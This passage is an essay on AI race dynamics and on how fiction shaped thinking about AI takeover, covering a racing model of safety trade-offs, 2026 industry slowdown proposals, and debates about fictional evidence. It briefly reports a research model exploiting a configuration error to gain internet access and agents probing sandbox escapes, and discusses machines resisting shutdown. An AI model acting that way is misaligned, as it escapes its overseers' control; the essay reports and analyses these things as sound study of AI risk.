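A month later, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on an extropian website, called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already studied the subject. Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, objected that a broad ban would require a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground, where less responsible people would continue it. He accepted narrow bans, such as one on machines that can reproduce in the wild. Joy's phrase "certain kinds of knowledge" is too vague to show which sort of ban he was defending, so it is unclear whether Kurzweil's objection applies to his proposal.

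Joy also noticed that a project started to beat a rival can continue after the rival is defeated. Fear of a German atomic bomb had driven the physicists at Los Alamos, but they kept working after Germany surrendered. He put this down mainly to momentum, since the first test was almost ready.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is a success with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

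The model has three other numbers:

- n is the number of teams.
- µ is the highest capability a team can have. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so a high µ means that skill matters more than taking risks.
- e is the enmity between teams. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, it does not care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

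The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. Suppose that all the teams have the same level of safety and one of them cuts its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

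s = µ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, which gives a 50 per cent risk of disaster, while five teams choose 1/5, which raises the risk to 80 per cent.

The five teams all cut corners on safety by the same amount, so the most capable one still wins, but with a much more dangerous machine. Yet a single team that insisted on complete safety would almost certainly lose to the other four.

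The risk of disaster is usually higher when the teams know more. The table shows this risk, calculated from the model's formulas, for a race where skill matters more (µ = 2).

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

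A team that knows only its own capability will take risks with safety if that capability is low, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the danger comes from a close race. The leader's safety level is then only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

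There are exceptions. If skill matters little and enmity is low, a race in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. But a race in which no team knows any capabilities, even its own, is never more dangerous than one with either kind of knowledge.

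Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers, joint projects and trust between teams. Their model is deliberately simple, and its results depend heavily on some of its assumptions. It assumes that the first AI settles the outcome, so teams gain nothing by finishing second and no one gets another attempt. It also assumes that teams judge the danger correctly. If they underestimate it, as people in a hurry often do, they will take even greater risks than the model predicts.

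In the model, precautions also never help a team win. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that systems need some safety to be effective in the real world. This is right about faults that customers notice, since nobody will pay for an assistant that deletes their files. But commercial pressure gives much less protection against a fault that appears only once a system is powerful enough to do serious damage.

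### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

By July 2026, people inside the industry were describing the same trap. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

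In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, though he added that progress would "still seem fast". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* lists his three steps: outside evaluators would get the same access to a company's systems as its employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic adopted the first step by itself, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

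*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace, though they did not all mean the same thing by it. Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers but do little about a race inside the laboratories.

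Outside evaluators who report on safety could let rivals make an agreement and check that the others were keeping it. Then nobody would have to cut corners just because they suspected everyone else of doing so. More information usually means more risk in the racing model, but the dangerous information there is about capability, and AI companies already reveal a lot of that whenever they release a model or publish test scores.

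President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's essay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports his position as "Whoever wins with AI wins". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes the refusal to rivalry with China and describes Congress as divided and inactive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

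In September 2026 the competitors asked for restraint and the American government turned them down. Cade would have found this familiar, but Vinge had imagined nearly the opposite, with frightened governments unable to restrain the competitors.

A request like this deserves suspicion because a general slowdown could suit whoever is ahead when it starts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. These are good reasons not to let Anthropic write the rules, but they don't show that the race is safe.

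### What the pauses cost

Two companies have stopped some of their work. One of them, OpenAI, paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their closed environments, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three weeks before it announced this publicly.

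On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the delay to safety and security concerns, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. But smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

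These pauses show that developers can resist the competitive pressure Vinge described, at least for a few weeks. They also roughly fit the racing model, in which a leader can spend some of its lead on safety but not much more than that. They do not show whether six weeks is enough, and extra time is useful only if developers know what to do with it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

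Amodei's rules for new models give a rough idea of how much competition matters. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it for research on more capable successors. But Amodei asked Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic calls its own rule an experiment, which may explain some of the difference. Competition probably explains the rest, since a company is less likely to fall behind by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders similarly asked for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind.

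Amodei also supported three bills to tighten American controls on exports of advanced technology such as AI chips. This is in tension with a call for international cooperation. In the racing model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a country that holds a rival back becomes safer only if its lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity. The Global Times was already describing his September plan as a technological barrier against China.

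The government's refusal may not last. The Business Times reports that public concern about AI and large Democratic victories in the November elections made safety legislation more likely.

### Companies in place of defence ministries

Colossus, the computer in *WarGames* and Skynet all belong to the American military, whereas the leading AI systems in 2026 belong to private companies that sell them to the public. Few early storytellers expected this. Karel Čapek came closest, with a factory whose shareholders refuse to limit production, but his company has no competitor because nobody else knows how to make robots. Joy, who worked for a technology company, correctly predicted in 2000 that private companies would take the lead.

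Customers and investors can keep a company racing even without a war or an enemy. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, less than two weeks before it announced its delay. Its investors seem to have been less alarmed than Čapek's would have been, because the shares rose by more than 10 per cent on the day of the announcement. That rise was partly a recovery from a fall the week before, and a single day's price is weak evidence of how investors would react to a delay of a year.

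Commercial development also changes how people hand over control. In *Colossus*, a president does it in a single decision that someone could have talked him out of. Companies sell AI to millions of customers who each delegate a small part of their work, so there is no single decision that anyone could oppose.

The race in fiction was in one respect harder to stop than the one between American AI companies. The American president in Jones's *Colossus* has no authority over the Soviet computer, whereas Congress could pass a single law imposing the same waiting period on Anthropic, OpenAI and every other American developer. That law would not bind developers in China, so the American and Chinese governments would still have to deal with the kind of race Jones described.

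## What researchers and officials took from fiction

D. F. Jones published *Colossus* in 1966, the year that Cade predicted "mechanical ministers", and the two men describe much the same race. Neither needed to have read the other, because by then anybody who followed the nuclear arms race and had heard of computers could have connected the two.

Claims that science fiction shaped AI research, or the reverse, often confuse three situations. A scientist may cite a story, which proves at least that the scientist knew it. A writer may consult a scientist, in which case the writer may have got the idea from the scientist. Or two people may have the same idea independently. The safest rule is to accept a claim of influence only if a document supports it, such as a citation, an acknowledgement or the person's own account.

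John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) features a program called a tapeworm that spreads through a computer network. John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox later wrote programs that moved between their office's computers. They called the programs worms and credited Brunner in their 1982 paper.

In 1970, I. J. Good described something very like George Eliot's planet of busy, unconscious machines, but the resemblance isn't enough to show that he took the idea from her. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a passage in which Good imagines a "zombie world" of machines that carries on in a complex way after people die out, but pointlessly, since nobody is there to take an interest. He gave this world a value of zero, which he thought better than many human societies, where the misery of the majority had made the total negative. Good may have read Eliot, but the passage doesn't refer to her, and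 a statistician used to adding up utilities could easily have come up with the idea himself.

### Turing and *Erewhon*

The most famous citation is Turing's mention of *Erewhon* in his 1951 talk about machines taking control. His 1950 paper also lists the novel's "Book of the Machines" chapters in its bibliography. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of the book in his late teens, and that it had "possibly" set him thinking about how to build an intelligent machine. She was writing after his death, so this is better evidence of what he liked to read than of where his research came from.

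Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant the warning. An article from Oxford University Press treats his remarks, and the reference to Butler, as mockery. It presents him as a voice of sanity at a time when newspapers predicted that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, wrote in 2004 that Turing's vision of machines taking control was no doubt "comic-strip stuff".

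The case for reading Turing's remark as mockery relies partly on a shortened quotation. The Oxford article reports that he called the prospect "remote", but his full phrase was "remote but not astronomically remote". He added that it was certainly something that could cause anxiety, and he thought that if it happened at all, it would almost certainly be within the next millennium. Giving a date suggests that he was not only joking, though an alarmist would have chosen a nearer one.

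The rival interpretation is that Turing believed the forecast and used irony to mock the people who could not bear it. He made much the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, which suggests he was serious. His usual target was intellectuals. In a 1948 report he listed objections to the idea of intelligent machines, beginning with people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He thought intellectuals felt this unwillingness as much as anyone and had more to lose. In the 1951 talk he expected them to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs.

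This interpretation fits the evidence better, but it makes Turing's prediction unusual. He expected machines to take control but, unlike Good or Norbert Wiener, did not suggest what people should do about it. His reference to Butler does not show whether he was joking, because a reader can take an idea from a satire seriously.

Turing's contemporaries disagreed about how seriously to take him. In 1949 he told The Times that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms, though a sonnet by a machine would be "better appreciated by another machine". The British Medical Journal decided that he probably did not mean this to be taken too seriously. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, did take him seriously and wrote to the newspaper, urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. His letter mentioned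 the Erewhonians' precautions against hostile machines, two years before Turing cited *Erewhon* in his talk.

Wiener cited Butler too. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he opened his 1959 lecture with Butler's predictions, admitted that they had not come true, and argued that things were different by then because machines were improving so quickly. Newspapers called him a new and better-educated Butler. Wiener drew on Butler and "The Monkey's Paw", which he had already used in an essay ten years earlier, to explain the danger, but he relied on the checkers program to show that it was real.

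### Good, Minsky and HAL

Good's debt to fiction is harder to establish. In his 1965 essay, he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need to make, and immediately added that it was curious how seldom others made this point outside science fiction. "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously," he wrote. He then mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one.

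He did not name the story. The remark proves that he read science fiction and knew it contained ideas like his own, but not that he got the intelligence explosion from it. It also shows that one way he used fiction was to find difficulties he had to address in his argument.

Within a few years of Good's 1965 essay, and partly because of it, Stanley Kubrick consulted him about supercomputers for *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A photograph shows Good on the set. In an article reproduced by Longterm Wiki, apparently from the Smithsonian's air and space museum, the writer gives a personal opinion that HAL was Good's work rather than Kubrick's or Arthur C. Clarke's. The photograph is good evidence that Good gave advice, but it doesn't show what the advice was.

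Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, also advised on the film. Jeremy Bernstein's New Yorker profile of Kubrick, which Afflictor reposts in part, named Minsky as a technical consultant before the film came out. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001: A Space Odyssey"*, Minsky remembers doubting that computers would understand what they were saying very well. In another Web of Stories recording, he describes drawing a pair of mechanical hands for the film's space module on the back of an envelope, and says Kubrick built exactly those. That part of the work took about three days.

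None of this concerns HAL's decision to kill the crew. The documents support the claim that leading computer scientists helped with the film, but not the claim that they warned Kubrick about machines that resist being switched off. Good's argument about the off switch dates from 1970, two years after the film, so any influence on that point could just as well have run from the film to Good.

In a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella "True Names", Minsky warned that people who leave a machine to choose its own methods may discover too late that it has misinterpreted their goals. He cited Colossus, HAL and Williamson's humanoids to show how a powerful machine might put its aims ahead of ours. This is the best-documented case of a leading AI researcher using these stories as examples of how AI could go wrong, though few of his colleagues would have looked for a contribution to their subject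 at the back of a science fiction book.

Minsky reportedly helped James P. Hogan with *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) as well. In the novel, scientists give an intelligent computer control of a space station and then provoke it, to find out whether they could still switch it off. Minsky's help alone would not show whether he or Hogan thought of the experiment.

### From Vinge to Yudkowsky and Bostrom

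Vinge wrote both stories and arguments, so his influence is difficult to classify. Eliezer Yudkowsky began his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* with a passage from Vinge's story collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. The passage is futurology from Vinge's introduction to one of the stories, where he explains that his attempt to extrapolate technology broke down at the point where minds surpass our own.

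Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) describes the Extropians' mailing list as a place where people shared and debated new ideas, and as perhaps the most important thing the Extropians' institute ran. *AI Risk & Opportunity* dates the list to 1991 and says that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later developed ideas from it in their public writings. Bostrom's paper also traces the idea of the singularity through Good and Vinge.

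The middle of this line is harder to document than its beginning and end. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and publishing them would require everybody's permission, so outsiders cannot check who proposed what during at least the first few years. Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled the timeline, at first wrote that the public record begins in 1998. He conceded that he had probably got the year wrong after a reader pointed out that the archive also held messages from 1996 and 1997.

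Even a complete archive would explain only part of the later theory. Vinge and Good could have given researchers the idea of machines that rapidly surpass people, but not the treatment of machines as maximisers of expected value, which came from decision theory, or the separation of intelligence from goals, for which Bostrom claimed Hume's support.

Muehlhauser also wrote that he had seen a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, and that he had found none. Perhaps later researchers had already absorbed everything useful or worked it out again.

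### What AI researchers read

These cases all concern a few famous people. Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty ordinary researchers in Britain about what they read for pleasure. Their paper, *What AI researchers read*, identifies six areas in which literature plays a role: the focus of research, choice of career, the formation of communities, communication, ethical thinking, and imagining future societies.

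In most of the examples, fiction had a fairly mild influence. Dillon (2022) reports in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made one team think about a cooler interface but did not give them their research ideas. A researcher on computers and emotion said that Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour. Another said that Isaac Asimov's robot stories had helped make them want to become an expert in cognitive robotics. A major research centre had named two common rooms after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, which a researcher there took as a hint that she ought to read them.

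That shared reading helps people in the field talk to one another, but Dillon worries that it may also keep others out, particularly because the favourite stories seem to be mostly by white British and American men. It could also narrow the dangers researchers think of, since they might be quick to recognise a rebellious robot but slower to recognise a government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes.

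Direct influence was rare. Dillon says that claims of it are often apocryphal, citing the communications satellite, which Clarke proposed in a letter to a technical magazine rather than in a story. Clarke's fiction did inspire Minsky to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory working unsuccessfully on a space elevator, a device for hauling things into orbit.

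The study is a pilot, and its six categories are meant as a basis for further research. Interviews with twenty people in one country cannot show how common any of these effects is. People are also unreliable about where their ideas came from, and may remember a novel more easily than a less exciting source, such as a conference. The interviews did not test whether researchers who read about dangerous machines later act differently on safety.

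### What the public recognises

Researchers often complain that films have given the public the wrong idea. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for *Scary Robots*, asking about eight common narratives, four hopes and four fears. The table gives the results for the fears. For concern and likelihood, it counts people who chose one of the three most extreme points on a ten-point scale.

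| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Cave and colleagues call the second of these "Uprising", but respondents saw only the sentence about computers becoming more powerful than us. Agreeing with that sentence does not imply expecting a machine revolt like the one in *The Terminator*. The sentence applies almost as well to Butler's gentle machines, or to the slow loss of influence that economists and AI researchers now describe.

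The survey results don't fit a simple theory in which stories cause the fear, because people seem able to worry about an idea the first time they meet it. Only a fifth of respondents had heard that people might come to prefer AI to human company, but half were concerned about it. Slightly fewer were concerned about powerful computers, a much more familiar idea.

Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction in their written answers. Six named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. That is too few to support any conclusion, and people can get an image of AI from a film without naming the film. A quarter of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, and Cave and colleagues link this partly to how films portray AI. But awareness of the "Uprising" idea was lower among people with less education and income, even though tabloid newspapers often illustrate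 even harmless AI news with a Terminator.

The survey's first and third fears also overlap, because the description of the first mentions relationships as well as jobs, and this may have muddled the answers. The results apply only to Britain, and to a time before most people had used a chatbot.

Newer British surveys have asked about more practical matters. NatCen, a social research institute, found that concern about five of six uses of AI rose between 2022/23 and 2024/25. Concern rose most about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare, from 44 to 59 per cent. In a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 people, seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of job losses (Euronews, 2026). These results show that people can fear AI without picturing killer robots. They cannot show whether films have increased that fear, because neither result concerns films.

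Journalists use the films. In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, broadcast in September 2026, the presenter Scott Detrow says he has been thinking about *The Terminator* for two years. Geoff Brumfiel, a science editor, prefers *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young programmer's trust and then leaves him locked in a building to die. He compares it with the attack on Hugging Face because in both cases people did not know how the machines would behave. *Ex Machina* is the better choice. A comparison with *The Terminator* would have led listeners to look for hatred in the agents' messages, but the messages were odd because they showed how absorbed the agents were in a test.

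### Two presidents at the cinema

The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later, in a White House meeting about nuclear missiles, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. After looking into it for a week, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

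This is about as strong as such evidence gets, with a named viewer, a question, an inquiry and a signed order. The film prompted the question, but Vessey could get an answer so quickly because specialists already knew about the weakness. One of them, the RAND Corporation engineer and government adviser Willis Ware, had been warning about the insecurity of shared computers since 1967, sixteen years before the president heard of the problem through the film. According to Kaplan, the film's writers had asked Ware whether a teenager could get into a military computer, and Ware had said yes, because officers who wanted to work from home might leave a line open.

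Reagan's directive addressed outsiders breaking into computer systems, as the teenager does in the story, but not whether a machine should control missiles. The hacking was the part of the story that officials could recognise as an existing problem, with people already responsible for it.

The second case is weaker. On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity tricks the crew of a submarine into sinking it. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

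Reed's "if" is important because officials were already working on AI when the film came out in July 2023. That same month, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had learned how easily AI can copy a voice. The film may have made Biden more enthusiastic about an order that his staff were drafting anyway, but it should not be credited with the order's contents. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

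### Why so little research followed before 2000

Scientists responded surprisingly little to Wiener and Good, given that presidents had responded to films. The association that Good called for in 1970 would have preceded Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute by thirty years. The institute first aimed to build a safe advanced AI itself, and only later turned to the safety of AI built by others. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute followed at Oxford in 2005.

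The obvious explanation is that the machines were too weak. Oxford University Press makes a version of this argument even about 2017. It says that nobody treats today's space travel as a catastrophic risk on the grounds that astronauts might one day bring home an incurable disease, and that the time to plan for dangerous AI is just as far off. The comparison is weakened by the fact that NASA did quarantine the first astronauts to return from the moon, in case they had brought back germs. But that was a precaution for a voyage that was taking place, and in 1970 no machine was anywhere near intelligent enough to need a similar precaution.

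The later history supports this explanation. Burden describes how neural networks improved dramatically from 2012 and gave researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like. This progress and the attention that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* received in 2014 attracted talent and money, and much of the new work was experimental. Earlier researchers could not have tested a language model for deception because no capable ones existed.

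The weakness of early machines explains the lack of experiments better than it explains the lack of theory. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did their early work without any impressive AI system to study. The mathematics of expected value they used had been available since the 1940s, and Good, a leading statistician who worked on probability and rational belief, knew it as well as anyone. He could have started the theoretical work in 1965 if he had thought it urgent.

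Failed forecasts probably also made the warnings less credible. In 1962 Good guessed that an intelligence explosion might come by 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website, now lists that prediction among the failures. A reader in 1990 who knew that the first date had passed would have had little reason to hurry because of the second. Good's argument does not depend on a date, but people with limited time reasonably judge a warning partly by the record of the person who gives it.

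The association with fiction made the warnings easier to dismiss. After Lord Mountbatten gave a speech about an "electronic brain" in 1946, references to Frankenstein appeared in the British press. Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist whose theory had given Butler his idea, was director of the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing was designing a computer. He wrote to The Times to calm the reaction, saying that the new machines would "in no way replace thought". Because he denied that thinking machines were coming, he gave readers no reason to ask what such machines might do.

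In 1949 The New York Times asked Wiener for an essay on the age of machines. He sent two drafts. According to Freethink, he warned in the second that machines would do what people ask, not what they ought to ask. The editor rejected both drafts and wanted to combine them, but Wiener declined. The essay went unpublished because of bad luck and poor copying facilities, not prejudice against science fiction.

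Fiction cannot be the main reason researchers were slow to take warnings about AI seriously, because physicists came to accept a danger that had appeared in a novel. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), and Leo Szilard read the book in 1932. The next year he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and he later tried to keep his patent on it secret, explaining that he knew what it would mean because he had read Wells. Szilard also had trouble persuading his colleagues at first. The discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938 changed their minds, and they could repeat the experiment in their own laboratories within weeks. I. J. Good never saw a comparable experiment for AI. He died in 2009, three years before neural networks began to advance rapidly.

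## Whether a story can be evidence about a real risk

Leo Szilard and other physicists needed laboratory experiments to find out whether uranium would sustain a chain reaction, because a novel could not have settled the question. Nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment on an AI takeover, so stories are a tempting substitute.

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that machines will one day overpower humanity, which means odds of 1 to 9. Learning that *The Terminator* exists should multiply those odds by

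P(film | danger is real) / P(film | danger is not real)

James Cameron needed a frightening villain whether or not AI was a real danger, so the likelihood ratio (the probability of his story if the danger is real, divided by its probability if it isn't) must be close to 1. Even a ratio of 1.1 would raise a 10 per cent estimate of the risk only to about 11 per cent.

### Yudkowsky's objection

According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, Eliezer Yudkowsky first warned about "fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complains that when he brings up advanced AI, people reply more than half the time with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He says they ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war?" as if it had happened on another planet much like Earth, even though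 they don't believe the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on the date of the Terminator's nuclear war.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a storyteller cannot say "I don't know" and has to pick one outcome and fill in the details, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over many. He parodies a story that tries to keep the uncertainty, in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent.

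He uses bits to measure how much a film assumes. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim, so it takes about 20 bits to pick out one possibility from a million. He suggests that a future like *The Matrix*, with people kept in capsules, might need 100 bits. Somebody who begins by asking whether that future will happen has skipped the first 98, nearly all the evidence needed. Because of the film, people also wonder who would win a war against robot armies and forget to ask what other kinds of mind engineers might build.

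Yudkowsky himself once made the mistake of treating fiction as evidence. In an argument about whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone pointed out that the most advanced character in one of Vernor Vinge's novels did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. He allows that Vinge's choice could be some evidence of what Vinge expected. In that case the evidence is Vinge's opinion, and his essays are a better source for it, because in a novel he might have weakened a character just to make the plot work.

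Yudkowsky's essay is less convincing about how much films distort people's judgment. He reasons that if glimpsing a single word can influence people's estimates, a two-hour film must distort them far more. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce many well-known experiments of that kind, and in the British survey by Cave and colleagues, people worried about ideas they had hardly heard of. His logical point that a film is poor evidence doesn't depend on the psychology, because it holds even for viewers the film doesn't influence.

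### Good-story bias

In 2002, Bostrom described a problem he called "good-story bias". If people judge how realistic a future is partly by films and novels, they will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories. A plot usually needs a conflict, villains the audience can see and some chance that the heroes will win. Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning. He says this may be much more probable than an invasion that heroes fight off, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

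Good-story bias would explain why killer robots are so much more famous than gradual disempowerment, which has no villain and might take longer than a human lifetime. Bostrom suggests shifting some probability from exciting disasters to dull ones, and possibly raising the total probability of disaster. The second suggestion is doubtful, because few films show the dullest future, in which engineers fix the faults in AI systems one at a time and nothing terrible happens. Correcting for the bias could therefore lower the estimate of total risk as easily as raise it. Nobody knows how large the correction should be, and Bostrom offers it only on the assumption that the bias exists.

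### Ten likely steps

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the two countries could also suspend relations for other reasons.

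Suppose a story about an AI takeover has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening regardless of the others. A reader who stops at any page will find the next step likely. But the chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11 per cent.

Multiplying the chances of each step in a story can understate the danger it describes. The steps are rarely independent. For example, a machine that has already taken over a company's computers will find the next step easier. If each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 60 per cent chance. Many details, such as the laboratory's location, don't affect the outcome, so their probabilities don't bear on the risk. There may also be other routes to the same outcome. If five independent stories each have an 11 per cent chance, the chance that at least one comes true is about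 43 per cent. An improbable story can therefore describe a fairly probable danger, but somebody has to show that the other routes exist.

Philosophers also make arguments with many steps. In an appendix to his 2002 paper, Bostrom sets out eleven steps leading to a future in which competition has eliminated everything people value, and he calls them "something like a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". It would be unfair to treat all eleven as uncertain and multiply their probabilities, because some are close to certain, such as the observation that human evolution is slow because human generations are long. Readers still need to check the doubtful steps one by one, as they would in a novel.

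### "Only science fiction"

In an 1890s essay called "The Extinction of Man", H. G. Wells complained that if a storyteller treated the end of humanity as a sober probability, every reviewer in London would call it utterly impossible. People still dismiss dangers because they have seen them in films, which is the reverse of the mistake Yudkowsky's acquaintances made. The existence of a film about an event hardly makes the event more or less likely. It would count against the event only if writers avoided real dangers, and there are plenty of films about epidemics, asteroids and nuclear war.

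The origin of an idea also does not settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Other chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaves, and they did not reject it for having come from a dream.

A person who fears AI only because of *The Terminator* should fear it less after noticing that they have no other reason. But anyone can examine the premises of Steve Omohundro's argument that a machine with a goal has reason to protect itself, without having seen a film. Pinker's complaint that storytellers project human ambition onto machines is a much better criticism than "only science fiction", because it identifies a premise that may be false.

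### What a made-up case can do

An imaginary case can refute a rule that is supposed to work in every case. Lawyers test the wording of a contract by inventing situations in which it would have absurd results, and programmers test software with strange inputs that no customer has typed yet. Jack Williamson tested the rule that machines should serve people and guard them from harm by imagining humanoids that follow it. Even though nobody has ever built a humanoid, anyone who proposes such a rule has to explain why their machines would not behave like his.

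A story can also show that an outcome is conceivable, meaning it contains no obvious contradiction. This helps rebut the claim that a machine could never harm people without hating them. Conceivability is a low standard, though, since the human power station in *The Matrix* is easy to imagine but would not work.

The author also controls what the characters think of. Isaac Asimov's robot Speedy gets stuck only because Donovan never mentions that his own life depends on the errand. A gap in a rule is worth worrying about if it remains after the obvious fix. Bostrom's example of a machine that paralyses people's faces to make them smile does better on this test than Speedy, because each fix he considers leaves the machine another unwanted way to meet its goal.

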